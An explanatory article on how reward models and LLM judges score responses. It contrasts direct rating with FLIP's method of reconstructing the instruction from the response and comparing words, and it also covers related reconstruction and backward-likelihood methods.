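# Scoring a response by reconstructing its instruction versus rating it directly

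## Reward models, LLM judges and the two ways of scoring

Developers of large language models routinely use one language model to grade another's output. A user or program gives the first model an instruction x, which can be any request. That model writes a response y, and a second model, called a reward model, scores the response. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training algorithm makes attempts like the highest-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward. The term "reward model" now covers any model whose scores are used to rank responses or train another model.

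In direct scoring, the usual method, a language model sees an instruction and a response and rates how good the response is. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) proposed a different method, FLIP, in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*. FLIP is a form of reconstruction scoring, in which the model sees only the response and guesses which instruction produced it. The score is the similarity between the guess and the real instruction. Wang and colleagues report that small language models separate good responses from bad ones much better this way than by rating them. The claim seems surprising because a model that never sees the instruction has less information than one that does.

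### What the scores are for

Some tasks need no reward model, because a program can run code against tests or compare a mathematical answer with the known one. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these tasks with requests for arbitrary text, where there is usually no reference answer and the prevailing practice is to have a model rate the response.

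The ratings can also be used after training. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses to the same instruction, the reward model scores each of them, and the user receives only the one with the highest score. The model does not change, so any gain comes entirely from the choice of response, and all the extra computation can be wasted if the reward model scores the responses inaccurately.

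The other use is training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each instruction and has the reward model score them. It then turns each score into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

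Both uses depend on differences between responses to the same instruction. A scorer that gives every response an 8 is useless here, even if 8 is a fair mark for each. In best-of-N the choice becomes arbitrary, and in GRPO every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that instruction. Small scoring errors can also have a large effect in GRPO. Suppose a scorer gives one response a 9 and the other seven an 8. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the 9 ends up more than two standard deviations above the average, and that one-point difference supplies the whole training signal for the instruction, even if it was a fluke.

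### Trained reward models and LLM judges

One way to obtain a reward model is to train it. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the standard recipe. Human labellers see an instruction with two responses and pick the better one, which yields a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. Developers then take a copy of a language model, fit it with a linear layer that outputs a single number r(x, y), and train it to predict the labellers' choices. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

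P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training minimises the average of log(1 + exp(r(x, y_rejected) − r(x, y_chosen))) over all the pairs. This loss is near zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected response's lead increases. Only training uses pairs. The trained classifier takes one response at a time and returns one real number, and exact ties are rare.

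The drawback is that training can take a lot of data. Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of small classifiers of this kind, was trained on 26 million preference pairs, according to Wang and colleagues. The labels are also noisy. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on several older preference sets peaks at 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagree with one another.

An LLM judge avoids that expense because it is a general-purpose language model prompted to evaluate responses, with no training on preference data. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) explored using strong models to judge open-ended answers and catalogued their weaknesses: biases towards answers in certain positions and towards long answers, a possible bias towards the judge's own answers, and limited reasoning ability. Some models fall between reward models and LLM judges.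 Prometheus and Selene, for example, are language models fine-tuned for judging, but they still write their verdicts as text.

Wang and colleagues leave trained classifiers out of their main comparison because, unlike FLIP, they need preference data. The comparison is therefore between two ways of prompting the same off-the-shelf model, and reconstruction could beat direct scoring without being the best reward model one could build.

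### Three formats of direct scoring

Direct scoring comes in three formats. In the versions Wang and colleagues tested, the model writes a short explanation and then gives its verdict in a fixed machine-readable form.

| Format | What the model sees | What it must output | How a ranking follows | Calls for 4 responses | Calls for 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The instruction and one response | A score from 1 to 10 | Sort the responses by score | 4 | 16 |
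| Listwise | The instruction and all the responses | The position of the best response in the list | The output names the winner | 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise | The instruction and two responses | "A" or "B" | Combine the results over all pairs, by voting or a tournament | 6 | 120 |

Listwise judging can in principle return a complete ranking. In these tests, the judge is prompted to name only the best response, which is enough to pick a winner.

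Pointwise judging is the natural fit for a reward model because it scores each response on its own. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how well models grade mathematical solutions, likewise distinguishes pairwise ranking, which is central to collecting preferences, from reward modelling, which requires calibrated absolute judgments. Wang and colleagues considered pointwise rating the only one of the three formats applicable to GRPO, where every response needs its own reward.

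The main weakness of LLM judges' ratings is that they are coarse. Girrbach and colleagues took 5,000 instructions, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and had 12 judge models rate every response ten times. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale and varied from run to run. Even the most consistent judges gave their own most common rating only 70 to 80% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so only 40 to 50% of the time. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two responses in about 42.5%.

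The same data suggest that using a finer scale to reduce ties does little for small judges. Moving from five points to ten cut the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's ties from about 43% of pairs to about 23%. The share of pairs in the right order rose by 10.1 percentage points and the share in the wrong order by 9.8, roughly what breaking those ties at random would have produced. The two other judges of 8 billion parameters or fewer show the same even split. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model did better, with rises of 11.1 points in the right order and 4.3 in the wrong order, although not every large judge did.

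A judge's measured accuracy also depends on how ties are counted. Girrbach and colleagues give the example of a judge that ties on half of all pairs, gets 40% right and gets 10% wrong. Breaking the ties at random gives it an accuracy of 65%. Counting every tie as an error would give 40%, and counting every tie as a success would give 90%.

Some of the lost information is still inside the model. Before a judge writes "7", it assigns a probability to every possible rating, and these probabilities can be used to compute a weighted average instead of taking the most likely rating. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this on a nine-point scale in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Taking the most likely rating produced ties on 35% of pairs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 17% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On those tied pairs, the weighted average picked the right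 response 69% of the time for Llama and 72% for GPT-4o, so the probabilities often favor the better response slightly even when the ratings tie. The method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which a written verdict does not include.

Comparing responses side by side forces a choice and avoids many of these ties, but the order of the responses can affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues found strong position bias in all the judges they tested, and most favoured the first answer. Shi, Ma and colleagues later tested 15 judges for this bias in *Judging the Judges*, using more than 150,000 evaluations of pairs and longer lists. They ran most of their experiments on pairs because judges perform better in that setting. Order can also affect pointwise rating. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that when a prompt lists the possible scores as options, models lean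 towards options at particular places in the list.

The usual remedy for order effects in pairwise judging is to judge each pair twice, once in each order. This doubles an already large number of comparisons, since N responses form N(N−1)/2 pairs. Sixteen responses need 120 comparisons, or 240 with both orders, while pointwise rating needs only 16 calls.

Pairwise comparisons may also fail to produce a consistent ranking. A judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found such violations in 15.22% of the sets of responses they checked with a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge. This figure includes cases where A ties with B and B with C but A does not tie with C, and most of the violations came from ties. The same judge's pointwise scores disagreed with its pairwise verdicts in 23.32% of cases, so the choice of format can change which response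 wins.

### Asking what the instruction was

Suppose the instruction is "Find the area of a circle with a radius of 3 cm", and the response explains that the circumference is 2πr and calculates it as about 18.85 cm. A model asked "Is this correct?" has to detect that the response answers a different question, even though its formula and arithmetic are right. A weak judge may well check the arithmetic, find no mistake and give a high mark. If the model instead sees only the response and is asked "What was asked?", the natural guess is "Find the circumference of a circle with a radius of 3 cm". Comparing that guess with the real instruction shows "circumference" in place of "area", which reveals the error without requiring the model to judge the response. This method could miss a calculation error, however, because a response that computed the area but got the number wrong could still lead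 to a guess that matched the instruction perfectly.

Like pointwise rating, reconstruction scoring scores each response in a separate call that doesn't include the other candidates. The order of candidates can't bias the score, and the number of calls grows linearly with the number of responses. The score measures textual similarity instead of being a mark out of ten, so it can take many more values. Some of any advantage over pointwise rating could therefore come from fewer ties rather than better discrimination, and a single accuracy figure can obscure the difference.

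### Why small models matter here

A large judge model often scores responses well enough, but running it takes a lot of computation. In Wang and colleagues' GRPO experiment, every training step used 24 instructions with eight responses each, so the reward model had to score 192 responses per step. That comes to 76,800 scores by step 400, a point at which they inspected the trained model, and a single response could run to 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They note that reward models often account for most of the computation in such work. A model with one or two billion parameters would need far less computation per score, but it would be useful only if its scores were good enough.

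Small models mostly perform poorly as direct judges. Wang and colleagues define "small" as 8 billion parameters or fewer, and cite a 41% drop in performance for judges of that size on the public leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Switching to side-by-side comparison does not reliably help. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o did better with pairwise judging, while smaller models often did better with pointwise judging, and suggest that a judge needs to be more powerful to use the extra context in a comparison.

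A small judge's accuracy also depends on how one derives a rating from its output. On the original RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses and chance is 50%, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached 69.6% when Wang, Zhang and Choi had it reason in writing and then took its most likely rating. It reached 79.3% when they dropped the written reasoning and took the weighted average of the possible ratings. The same change raised GPT-4o from 85.1% to 88.0%, so the gap between the two models narrowed from 15.5 points to 8.7. Wang, Zhang and Choi's explanation is that written reasoning commits the model to one line of thought and leaves little of the uncertainty that the average would have used.

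For their comparison with FLIP, Wang and colleagues used a pointwise prompt for an explanation followed by a written score, which is the weaker of those two set-ups. That choice is defensible because many users of a model see only its text, and FLIP too works from text alone. But anyone running a small open model on their own hardware can read its probabilities, so for them reconstruction has to beat the stronger version of direct scoring.

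## Scoring by reconstructing the instruction

To score a response y, FLIP has a language model read y and write x', its guess at the instruction. A short program then measures how many words x' shares with the real instruction x.

### From the response to a guess

Wang and colleagues' prompt tells the model to act as an "instruction reconstructor" and write the single instruction that would most plausibly have produced the response. The guess should cover the user's intent, the output format and any constraints. It should be concise, add nothing that the response doesn't support, and avoid relying on the response's particular phrasing or examples. These limits matter because the comparison penalises every extra word.

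The model writes a short explanation and then its guess, as two JSON fields. The code that Wang and colleagues released uses only the guess in the comparison.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the result depends on the prompt's exact wording by trying three versions with Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. FLIP's average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 31.0%, 32.2% and 31.5% with the three prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was 0.49 points, compared with 0.70 for pointwise rating, 0.71 for pairwise and 1.56 for listwise. They conclude that FLIP is the most robust of the four methods. With only three prompts per method, the difference from pointwise and pairwise rating is too small to mean much, but FLIP's accuracy clearly doesn't depend on one particular wording.

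### Word-level F1

Before comparing the two instructions, the program converts both to lower case, removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces. A script on Hugging Face, derived from the scorer for the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD, does the same clean-up.

Suppose that after this the guess has n' words, the real instruction has n words, and they have m words in common. Precision is the share of the guess's words that appear in the real instruction, m/n'. Recall is the share of the real instruction's words that appear in the guess, m/n. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to:

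F1 = 2m / (n + n')

The score is 1 when both texts contain exactly the same words and 0 when they share none. Word order makes no difference. A repeated word adds the smaller of its two counts to m, so if "of" appears twice in the instruction and three times in the guess, it adds two.

The earlier example, "Find the area of a circle with a radius of 3 cm", has nine words after the clean-up. If the response calculates the circumference and the model guesses "Find the circumference of a circle with a radius of 3 cm", eight of the nine words match and F1 is 16/18, or 0.89. This high score for a response to the wrong question is acceptable as long as a correct response scores higher, and a correct response would score 1 if the model guessed the instruction word for word.

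But the model might phrase its guess differently. Suppose it reads a correct response and writes "Calculate the area of a circle whose radius is 3 cm". This means the same as the real instruction, but only six of its nine words match, so F1 is 12/18, or 0.67. The correct response now scores lower than the wrong one. F1 gives every word the same weight, so swapping "area" for "circumference" lowers the score as much as swapping "find" for "calculate".

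### The atomic-bomb example

Wang and colleagues illustrate FLIP with the instruction "Reasons for and against the use of the atomic bomb in 1945." It comes from the Focus subset of RewardBench 2, which tests whether a scorer can pick out good, on-topic responses to general requests. The good response gives arguments on each side, while the rejected one describes how American public opinion changed before and after the bombings.

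From the good response, the model inferred a request for a "balanced analysis of the decision to use atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki", covering the reasons for and against in a neutral tone. From the rejected response, it inferred a request for a "comprehensive overview of the shift in public opinion", including the reasons for the shift and its impact. Both guesses are reasonable, and a person comparing them with the original instruction would see at once which response was off-topic.

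After the clean-up, the real instruction has ten words: reasons, for, and, against, use, of, atomic, bomb, in, 1945. The results below come from applying the stated rules to the printed texts.

| | Good response | Off-topic response |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the guess | 29 | 32 |
| Words in common | 8 (reasons, for, and, against, use, of, atomic, in) | 7 (reasons, for, and, of, atomic, in, 1945) |
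| Precision | 8/29 = 0.276 | 7/32 = 0.219 |
| Recall | 8/10 = 0.800 | 7/10 = 0.700 |
| F1, recomputed | 16/39 = 0.410 | 14/42 = 0.333 |
| F1, as printed in the paper | 0.341 | 0.318 |

The recomputed scores don't match the ones Wang and colleagues print, although both sets rank the good response first. The rule doesn't seem to be the cause, because it exactly reproduces the printed scores for two of their other examples, about animated films and the meaning of "politics". The printed atomic-bomb scores equal 14/41 and 14/44, which the rule would give if the real instruction had 12 words after the clean-up and each guess matched seven of them. Wang and colleagues may therefore have scored a slightly different version of the instruction.

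The margin is small, 0.077 when recomputed and 0.023 as printed. If the 12-word explanation is right, both guesses would match the same number of words, and the good response would score higher in the printed scores only because its guess is three words shorter.

The recomputed margin is also fragile. Neither guess matches "bomb", because one contains "bombs" and the other "bombings", and the program treats these as three unrelated words. Changing "the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki" to "the use of the atomic bomb on Hiroshima and Nagasaki" in the guess for the off-topic response would preserve its meaning. But the guess would then match nine words out of 34 and score 18/44, or 0.409, compared with 0.410 for the good response.

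Even the good response scores far below 1, mainly because its guess is almost three times as long as the instruction. A 29-word guess containing all ten words of the instruction would still score only 20/39, or 0.51. Absolute scores therefore depend heavily on the real instruction's length, and a 0.4 for one instruction isn't comparable with a 0.4 for another. This matters little for best-of-N sampling and GRPO (the reinforcement learning method described earlier), because they only compare scores among responses to the same instruction. But those scores must be in the right order, and here a change of phrasing could nearly erase the difference in score between an on-topic and an off-topic response.

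### The derivation and what it assumes

Wang and colleagues also give a probabilistic justification. A model can write many different guesses for the same response, so they treat both the guess x' and the score r as random. The chain rule of probability splits their joint probability into two factors:

p(r, x' | x, y) = p(r | x, x', y) · p(x' | x, y)

The left factor on the right-hand side is the probability of a score given the two instructions and the response. The program compares only x with x', so y drops out. The other factor is the probability of a guess. The model sees only the response, so x drops out. Summing over all possible guesses then gives the probability of each score:

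p(r | x, y) = Σ p(r | x, x') · p(x' | y), summed over every possible x'

Both simplifications are true by construction, because they only describe what information is available at each step. But they limit how well r can measure quality. Because the score depends on the response only through the guess, a flaw that leaves the guess unchanged can't lower the score. The derivation shows how FLIP produces a score, but only experiments can show whether that score tracks quality.

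The sum covers every text the model could write, so nobody can compute it exactly. Wang and colleagues approximate it as s(x, x'_MAP), where s is the similarity measure and x'_MAP is the most probable guess given the evidence (MAP stands for "maximum a posteriori"). They justify this by assuming that the probability is sharply concentrated around one guess and that small changes to that guess barely change the similarity.

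The probability is concentrated only if the response contains enough detail to identify what someone asked. Wang and colleagues argue that detailed responses usually do, and report finding no case in their data where different instructions led to the same response. But a response can determine the meaning of an instruction without determining its wording. For example, "Find the area of a circle with a radius of 3 cm" and "Calculate the area of a circle whose radius is 3 cm" are separate terms in the sum, and a model could easily give each a substantial probability.

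Spreading the probability over paraphrases is a problem because word-level F1 doesn't give them all similar scores, as the circle and atomic-bomb examples show. Wang and colleagues prefer F1 partly because it is more sensitive than other measures to differences in wording. That is a sensible reason, but it conflicts with the assumption that small changes to the guess barely matter.

The implementation samples one guess and scores it, rather than searching for the most probable guess. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of reproducing the real instruction exactly, which scores 1, and a 60% chance of writing one of several paraphrases, each of which scores 0.67. If no single paraphrase is more likely than the exact wording, the most probable guess scores 1. The average over all guesses is 0.80, but a single sample scores either 1 or 0.67, so two equally good responses can differ by a third of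 a point by chance. FLIP therefore computes a noisy estimate of the average similarity, rather than the similarity of the most probable guess.

Averaging the scores of several guesses would reduce this noise but would require another call for each guess. Wang and colleagues average their benchmark results over five runs, which makes their estimate of FLIP's accuracy more reliable but doesn't reduce the noise in each score. Across the 13 small models they tested, the standard deviation of FLIP's accuracy between runs ranged from 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.1 to 2.3 for pointwise rating. Someone with access to the model's internal probabilities could avoid sampling by computing how probable the real instruction is given the response, but FLIP needs only the model's text output.

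### System prompts, conversations and cost

Many applications send a model two texts: a system prompt, in which the developer sets standing rules, and a user prompt with the actual request. In this case FLIP shows the model the response together with the user prompt and asks it to infer only the system prompt. The score is the F1 between the real and the inferred system prompt:

r(x, y) = F1(x_sys, x'_sys), where the model infers x'_sys from y and x_user

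If the system prompt says "Answer in formal English and never give medical advice", a response scores well when its style and content reveal those rules. How well it answers the user's question matters only to the extent that it affects the guess about the rules. Wang and colleagues handle multi-turn conversations similarly, giving the model the earlier turns as context.

Wang and colleagues also compare the tokens that direct scoring and FLIP use in each call:

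| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | Instruction and response | Explanation and answer |
| FLIP | Response | Explanation and answer |

Since FLIP doesn't read the instruction, they expect it to be cheaper in most cases. But the "answer" in the last column is longer for FLIP, which ends with a whole instruction, than for a pointwise judge, which ends with a number. In the atomic-bomb example, leaving out the instruction saves 12 words of input, but the guess for the good response adds 35 words of output. Output usually costs more per token because a language model generates it one token at a time but can process its input in parallel. FLIP is likely to save money when instructions are long and guesses are short. It could cost more for a one-line instruction, although the response and the explanation will often be much longer than both the instruction and the guess.

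### Why count words?

F1 compares two instructions by counting the words they share, but language models can compare their meanings. Wang and colleagues tested eight alternatives to F1, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write the guesses. Two use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a word or text. The table gives the accuracy on RewardBench 2, averaged over the four models. Picking at random would give 25%.

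| Similarity measure | What it compares | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level F1 | Shared words, in any order | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | Each word's embedding with those of the other text | 36.1% |
| F1 of BLEU and ROUGE-L | The harmonic mean of the two measures below | 35.3% |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order | 35.2% |
| BLEU | Shared sequences of up to four words | 34.9% |
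| Qwen3-32B as judge | The model writes a similarity score | 31.8% |
| RoBERTa-Large embeddings | One embedding for each whole text | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | The model writes a similarity score | 27.3% |
| The reward model as judge | The model that wrote the guess also writes a similarity score from 0 to 1 | 21.0% |

Wang and colleagues suggest three reasons for F1's lead, based on examples they annotated by hand. The first is that a flawed response often leads to a guess that resembles the real instruction but asks for something slightly different. In their example, one instruction asks for three causes of the French Revolution and the other for an overview of it focused on the causes. Because the meanings are close, the two embeddings may be nearly identical, while the F1 score for the instructions as they word them is only 0.53. They also argue that instructions are usually short,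 which makes embeddings noisier, and that a single name or date can change what an instruction asks for. For example, "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings but no words in common.

These explanations are plausible, but the results only partly support them. BERTScore also uses embeddings and comes within 1.3 points of F1 overall. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model it does slightly better than F1, at 35.7% against 35.5%, so the paper's statement that F1 is best across all reward models isn't quite right. F1's lead comes mostly from the two larger models, where it is 2.2 and 2.6 points, and FLIP's accuracy with these four Qwen models varied between runs with a standard deviation of about two points. The gap between BERTScore and the RoBERTa embeddings is much bigger, which suggests that comparing texts word by word matters more than requiring exact matches. RoBERTa-Large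 also represents whole-text embeddings poorly, because it was trained to fill in missing words rather than to place similar sentences close together. A dedicated sentence-embedding model might do better.

Language models may have done worse than F1 as similarity judges partly because their scores were coarse, a problem that also affects pointwise rating. Wang and colleagues take the poor results as further evidence that language models struggle with fine-grained judgment. But when the reward model scored similarity itself, the two smallest models had accuracies of 12.8% and 15.3%, well below the 25% or so expected from a judge with no ability if ties were broken at random. Wang and colleagues count ties and unreadable outputs as errors in their benchmark tests, and a small model that keeps writing "0.8" would produce many ties. Coarse scores can't explain the RoBERTa result, since embeddings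 give finely graded scores that rarely tie.

F1 fails completely when the guess is in a different language from the instruction, which can happen when a model answers in its default language. For such cases, Wang and colleagues recommend having a language model judge the similarity, though a small judge would be a weak substitute according to their comparison.

### Earlier uses of reconstruction

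Researchers were checking texts by reconstructing their inputs well before FLIP. *Char2char Generation with Reranking for the E2E NLG Challenge* (Agarwal, Dymetman and Gaussier, 2018) describes a system that turns structured facts about a restaurant, such as its name and what it is near, into a description. The main model tended to leave facts out, so the researchers trained a second model to recover the facts from the description and catch these omissions. If a description doesn't mention what the restaurant is near, the second model will probably leave that fact out too.

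Agarwal and colleagues' system generated a ranked list of candidate descriptions for each set of facts, then used the reverse model to reconstruct the facts from each description. It calculated the edit distance between the original and reconstructed facts, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. The system picked the highest-ranked description with a distance of zero, or the main model's top-ranked description if there was none. They used reconstruction as a pass-or-fail test, whereas FLIP gives every response a graded score. They credit a similar technique that Chisholm, Radford and Hachey used in 2017 to generate one-sentence biographies.

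Reconstruction is much easier in this setting because the facts in the challenge data came in a fixed order and format. A complete description therefore has essentially one correct reconstruction, with no paraphrases to account for. The assumptions in FLIP's derivation fit this task far better than they fit open-ended instructions.

The measured benefit was nevertheless unclear. On BLEU, which here measures overlap with descriptions written by people, the system scored 0.666 with the reverse model and 0.667 without it. Agarwal and colleagues say that reranking made the descriptions more complete but that BLEU fell. They found that the human descriptions also left facts out, so a complete description could match them less well. But the challenge's human evaluation covered only their main entry, which used a different reranking method, so it can't show whether the reverse model helped.

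A closer relative of FLIP appeared in 2023. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed a set of measures for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and uses them to answer a question. One of these measures, "answer relevance", asks whether the answer addresses the question. A language model reads the answer and writes n questions that it might be answering. An embedding model turns these questions and the real one, q, into embeddings, and the score is their average similarity:

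AR = (1/n) · Σ sim(q, qᵢ), summed over the n generated questions

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Apart from the similarity measure, Ragas differs from FLIP mainly in averaging over several guessed questions, which gives a less noisy estimate of the average similarity than FLIP's single sample. Es and colleagues note that answer relevance doesn't take factual accuracy into account. They measure that separately by splitting the answer into individual claims and having a language model check each one against the retrieved documents.

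Es and colleagues compared reconstruction with direct scoring three years before Wang and colleagues did. They took 50 Wikipedia pages and had ChatGPT write a question about each, with a normal answer and a deliberately incomplete one. Two people decided which answer was more relevant. Answer relevance, the reconstruction score, agreed with them on 78% of the pairs, where chance is 50%. ChatGPT agreed with them on 52% when it scored each answer from 0 to 10, with ties broken at random, and on 40% when it was asked to choose the better answer.

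The gap is large, and treating ties as errors didn't create it. However, fifty pairs is a small sample, and the weaker answers were all incomplete, which is the kind of flaw that should lead to a different question. The result supports using reconstruction to detect incomplete answers, but it provides little evidence about answers that are complete and wrong.

Wang and colleagues describe FLIP as, to their knowledge, the first use of this kind of inference for reward modelling that needs only a model's text output. Ragas had already scored answers by reconstruction through a commercial model's public interface, so FLIP's novelty is in using the method with small models, for general instructions and as a training signal. The R package *ragR* (2026) still includes Ragas's answer relevance among its four core measures.

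Direct scoring can also outperform reconstruction when developers put more work into the judges. *ARES* (2023) creates a separate judge model for each part of a retrieval system, including one that classifies whether an answer is relevant. Its reported accuracy on answer relevance was on average 14.4 percentage points higher than Ragas's across six datasets. But ARES used tailored judges and Ragas used an off-the-shelf model, so the comparison doesn't show that direct scoring is better when both methods use the same model.

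## Scoring by the probability of the instruction given the response

A model can score a response by reconstruction without writing a guess. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program can therefore show the model the response, follow it with the real instruction, and record the probability that the model gives each token of the instruction. The product of these probabilities is the backward likelihood, p(x|y). Programs usually add logarithms instead:

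log p(x|y) = Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y), summed over the tokens of x

Suppose the instruction is again "Find the area of a circle with a radius of 3 cm", and the model gives "Find" a probability of only 0.4 after either response because "Calculate" would fit as well. It gives "area" a probability of 0.9 after a response that works out the area, and 0.05 after one that works out the circumference. If the other tokens are equally likely in both cases, the correct response scores 18 times as high. The choice of verb lowers both scores by the same factor, so it can't change the ranking the way it can in FLIP.

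FLIP estimates the average similarity between the instruction and all the guesses the model might write. If similarity is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, this average is p(x|y). Estimating it by sampling guesses would be impractical, since almost every guess would score 0. Computing it from the token probabilities gives the exact value, even when it is one in a billion.

### Why generic responses score low

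Bayes' rule connects the backward likelihood to p(y|x), the probability of writing this response to this instruction:

p(x|y) = p(y|x) · p(x) / p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of the response averaged over all the instructions people might give. All responses to the same instruction have the same p(x), so ranking them by p(x|y) gives the same order as ranking them by p(y|x)/p(y). This ratio measures how much more likely a response becomes once the instruction is known.

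Suppose one response is vague, along the lines of "It depends on several factors", and another is specific.

| | Vague response | Specific response |
|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x) | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| p(y) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| p(y\|x) / p(y) | 2 | 50 |
| p(x\|y), if p(x) = 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

The vague response is four times as likely as the specific one given the instruction, so a scorer that used p(y\|x) would choose it. But the vague response is also likely given many other instructions, so dividing by p(y) puts the specific response ahead by a factor of 25.

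The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information between instruction and response. Researchers used this quantity well before reward models became common. *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) cites work from 2016 onwards that optimised mutual information to make generated replies more diverse. The ratio does not measure whether the response is true. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" identifies its question about as clearly as the correct answer does.

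### Separate models don't obey Bayes' rule

The identity above holds within a single probability distribution, but in practice p(x|y) and p(y|x) often come from two different models. In *BAYESPROMPT*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained to read text backwards is not a transformation of the forward model, because it learns its own internal representations. When they infer prompts from answers, they take both p(y|x) and p(x) from a forward model and use the backward model only for a starting point.

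Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found this mismatch in *LEDOM*, where they trained forward and backward models with the same architecture on the same data. In theory both could learn the same distribution, but the backward models learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. Using a single model and prompting it to work in the other direction doesn't guarantee consistency either. The ratio p(y|x)/p(y) therefore describes what an ideal backward scorer would favour, and a real one adds its own errors.

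A developer could avoid the mismatch by computing log p(y|x) − log p(y) with one forward model. But log p(y) requires the probability of a response with no instruction before it, and chat training does little to make the model's estimate of it accurate.

### Reversing the scoring and reversing the training

One way to get a backward scorer is to give an ordinary model the response first, followed by a phrase such as "is the answer to" and then the instruction. Another is to train a new model on text with its tokens reversed, so that it predicts each token from those that come after it in the original order. Yerram and colleagues tried both and called their models Time-Reversed Language Models (TRLM). TRLM-Fo uses the first method, TRLM-Ba was trained only on reversed text, and TRLM-FoBa was trained on text in both orders.

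The main test was best-of-N sampling on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 general requests. Google's Gemini-Pro-1.0 wrote 16 responses to each request, and each scorer chose one. GPT-4 then compared the chosen response with one of its own. The win rates below are corrected for GPT-4's preference for longer responses.

| How the response was chosen | Quantity scored | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| TRLM-Ba | Instruction given response | 32.44% |
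| TRLM-FoBa, reading backwards | Instruction given response | 31.18% |
| TRLM-FoBa, reading forwards | Instruction given response | 30.55% |
| TRLM-Fo | Instruction given response | 29.19% |
| Gemini's own probabilities | Response given instruction | 27.05% |
| Ordinary model of the same class as TRLM | Response given instruction | 24.27% |
| No choice, one response only | – | 24.38% |

TRLM-Fo and the ordinary model were trained on the same data in the normal order, so the 4.9-point difference between them comes from the direction of scoring. Training on reversed text adds another 3.3 points. Scoring forwards with the ordinary model was no better than taking a single response.

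The gains were much smaller when Yerram and colleagues reranked responses from Mixtral, an open model family. For the larger Mixtral model, TRLM-Ba reached 31.84%, compared with 30.74% for the model's own probabilities. TRLM-Fo reached 31.95%, so training on reversed text brought no benefit for this model. For the smaller model, which was measured against the larger one, TRLM-Ba led by only 0.6 points. The standard errors on the uncorrected win rates were 1.2 to 1.5 points, so neither lead is convincing.

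Yerram and colleagues also derived the effect of training a model on these scores while keeping it close to its original behaviour. Rewarding log p(y|x) gives a new model proportional to p(y|x)^(1+α), where α depends on how far the developer lets the model move from the original. This only makes likely responses likelier, as lowering the sampling temperature would. Rewarding log p(x|y) gives p(y|x) · p(x|y)^α. By Bayes' rule, that equals p(y|x)^(1+α) / p(y)^α up to a constant, which has the same effect but also penalises generic responses.

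Yerram and colleagues add a toy model of how this could remove errors. In it, a forward model confuses each question with those that differ by one word, such as "area" and "circumference" in the circle example, and so sometimes answers the wrong question. A backward model likewise confuses answers that differ by one word. If the answers to neighbouring questions always differ by more than one word, the backward model gives the real question zero probability after a wrong answer, and multiplying the two models' probabilities eliminates that answer. The assumptions, which they call stylized, exclude the case where a correct and an incorrect answer differ by one number.

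#### Finding sources and catching harmful requests

The direction of scoring made a far bigger difference in a test on news articles, where the task was to find the sentence in an article that supports a given line of its summary. Yerram and colleagues measured success by the similarity between the chosen sentence and the summary line. Scoring each sentence by p(summary line | sentence) gave an average similarity of 45.0 with TRLM-Fo and 53.2 with TRLM-Ba. Scoring by p(sentence | summary line) gave 9.3 with an ordinary model and 7.6 with a backward-trained one.

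Yerram and colleagues explain this by the amount of information in each text, since it is easier to predict a summary from an article than the reverse. A simpler reason is also that the weaker method compares the probabilities of different sentences, some of which are short or predictable whatever the summary contains. The better method always scores the same summary line, so it avoids this problem. Much of the gap may therefore come from the weakness of the uncorrected forward score. On the MS MARCO dataset, where the task was to rank ten candidate passages for each question, TRLM-Fo beat forward scoring by only 1.5 points on the main ranking measure, 54.5 to 53.0.

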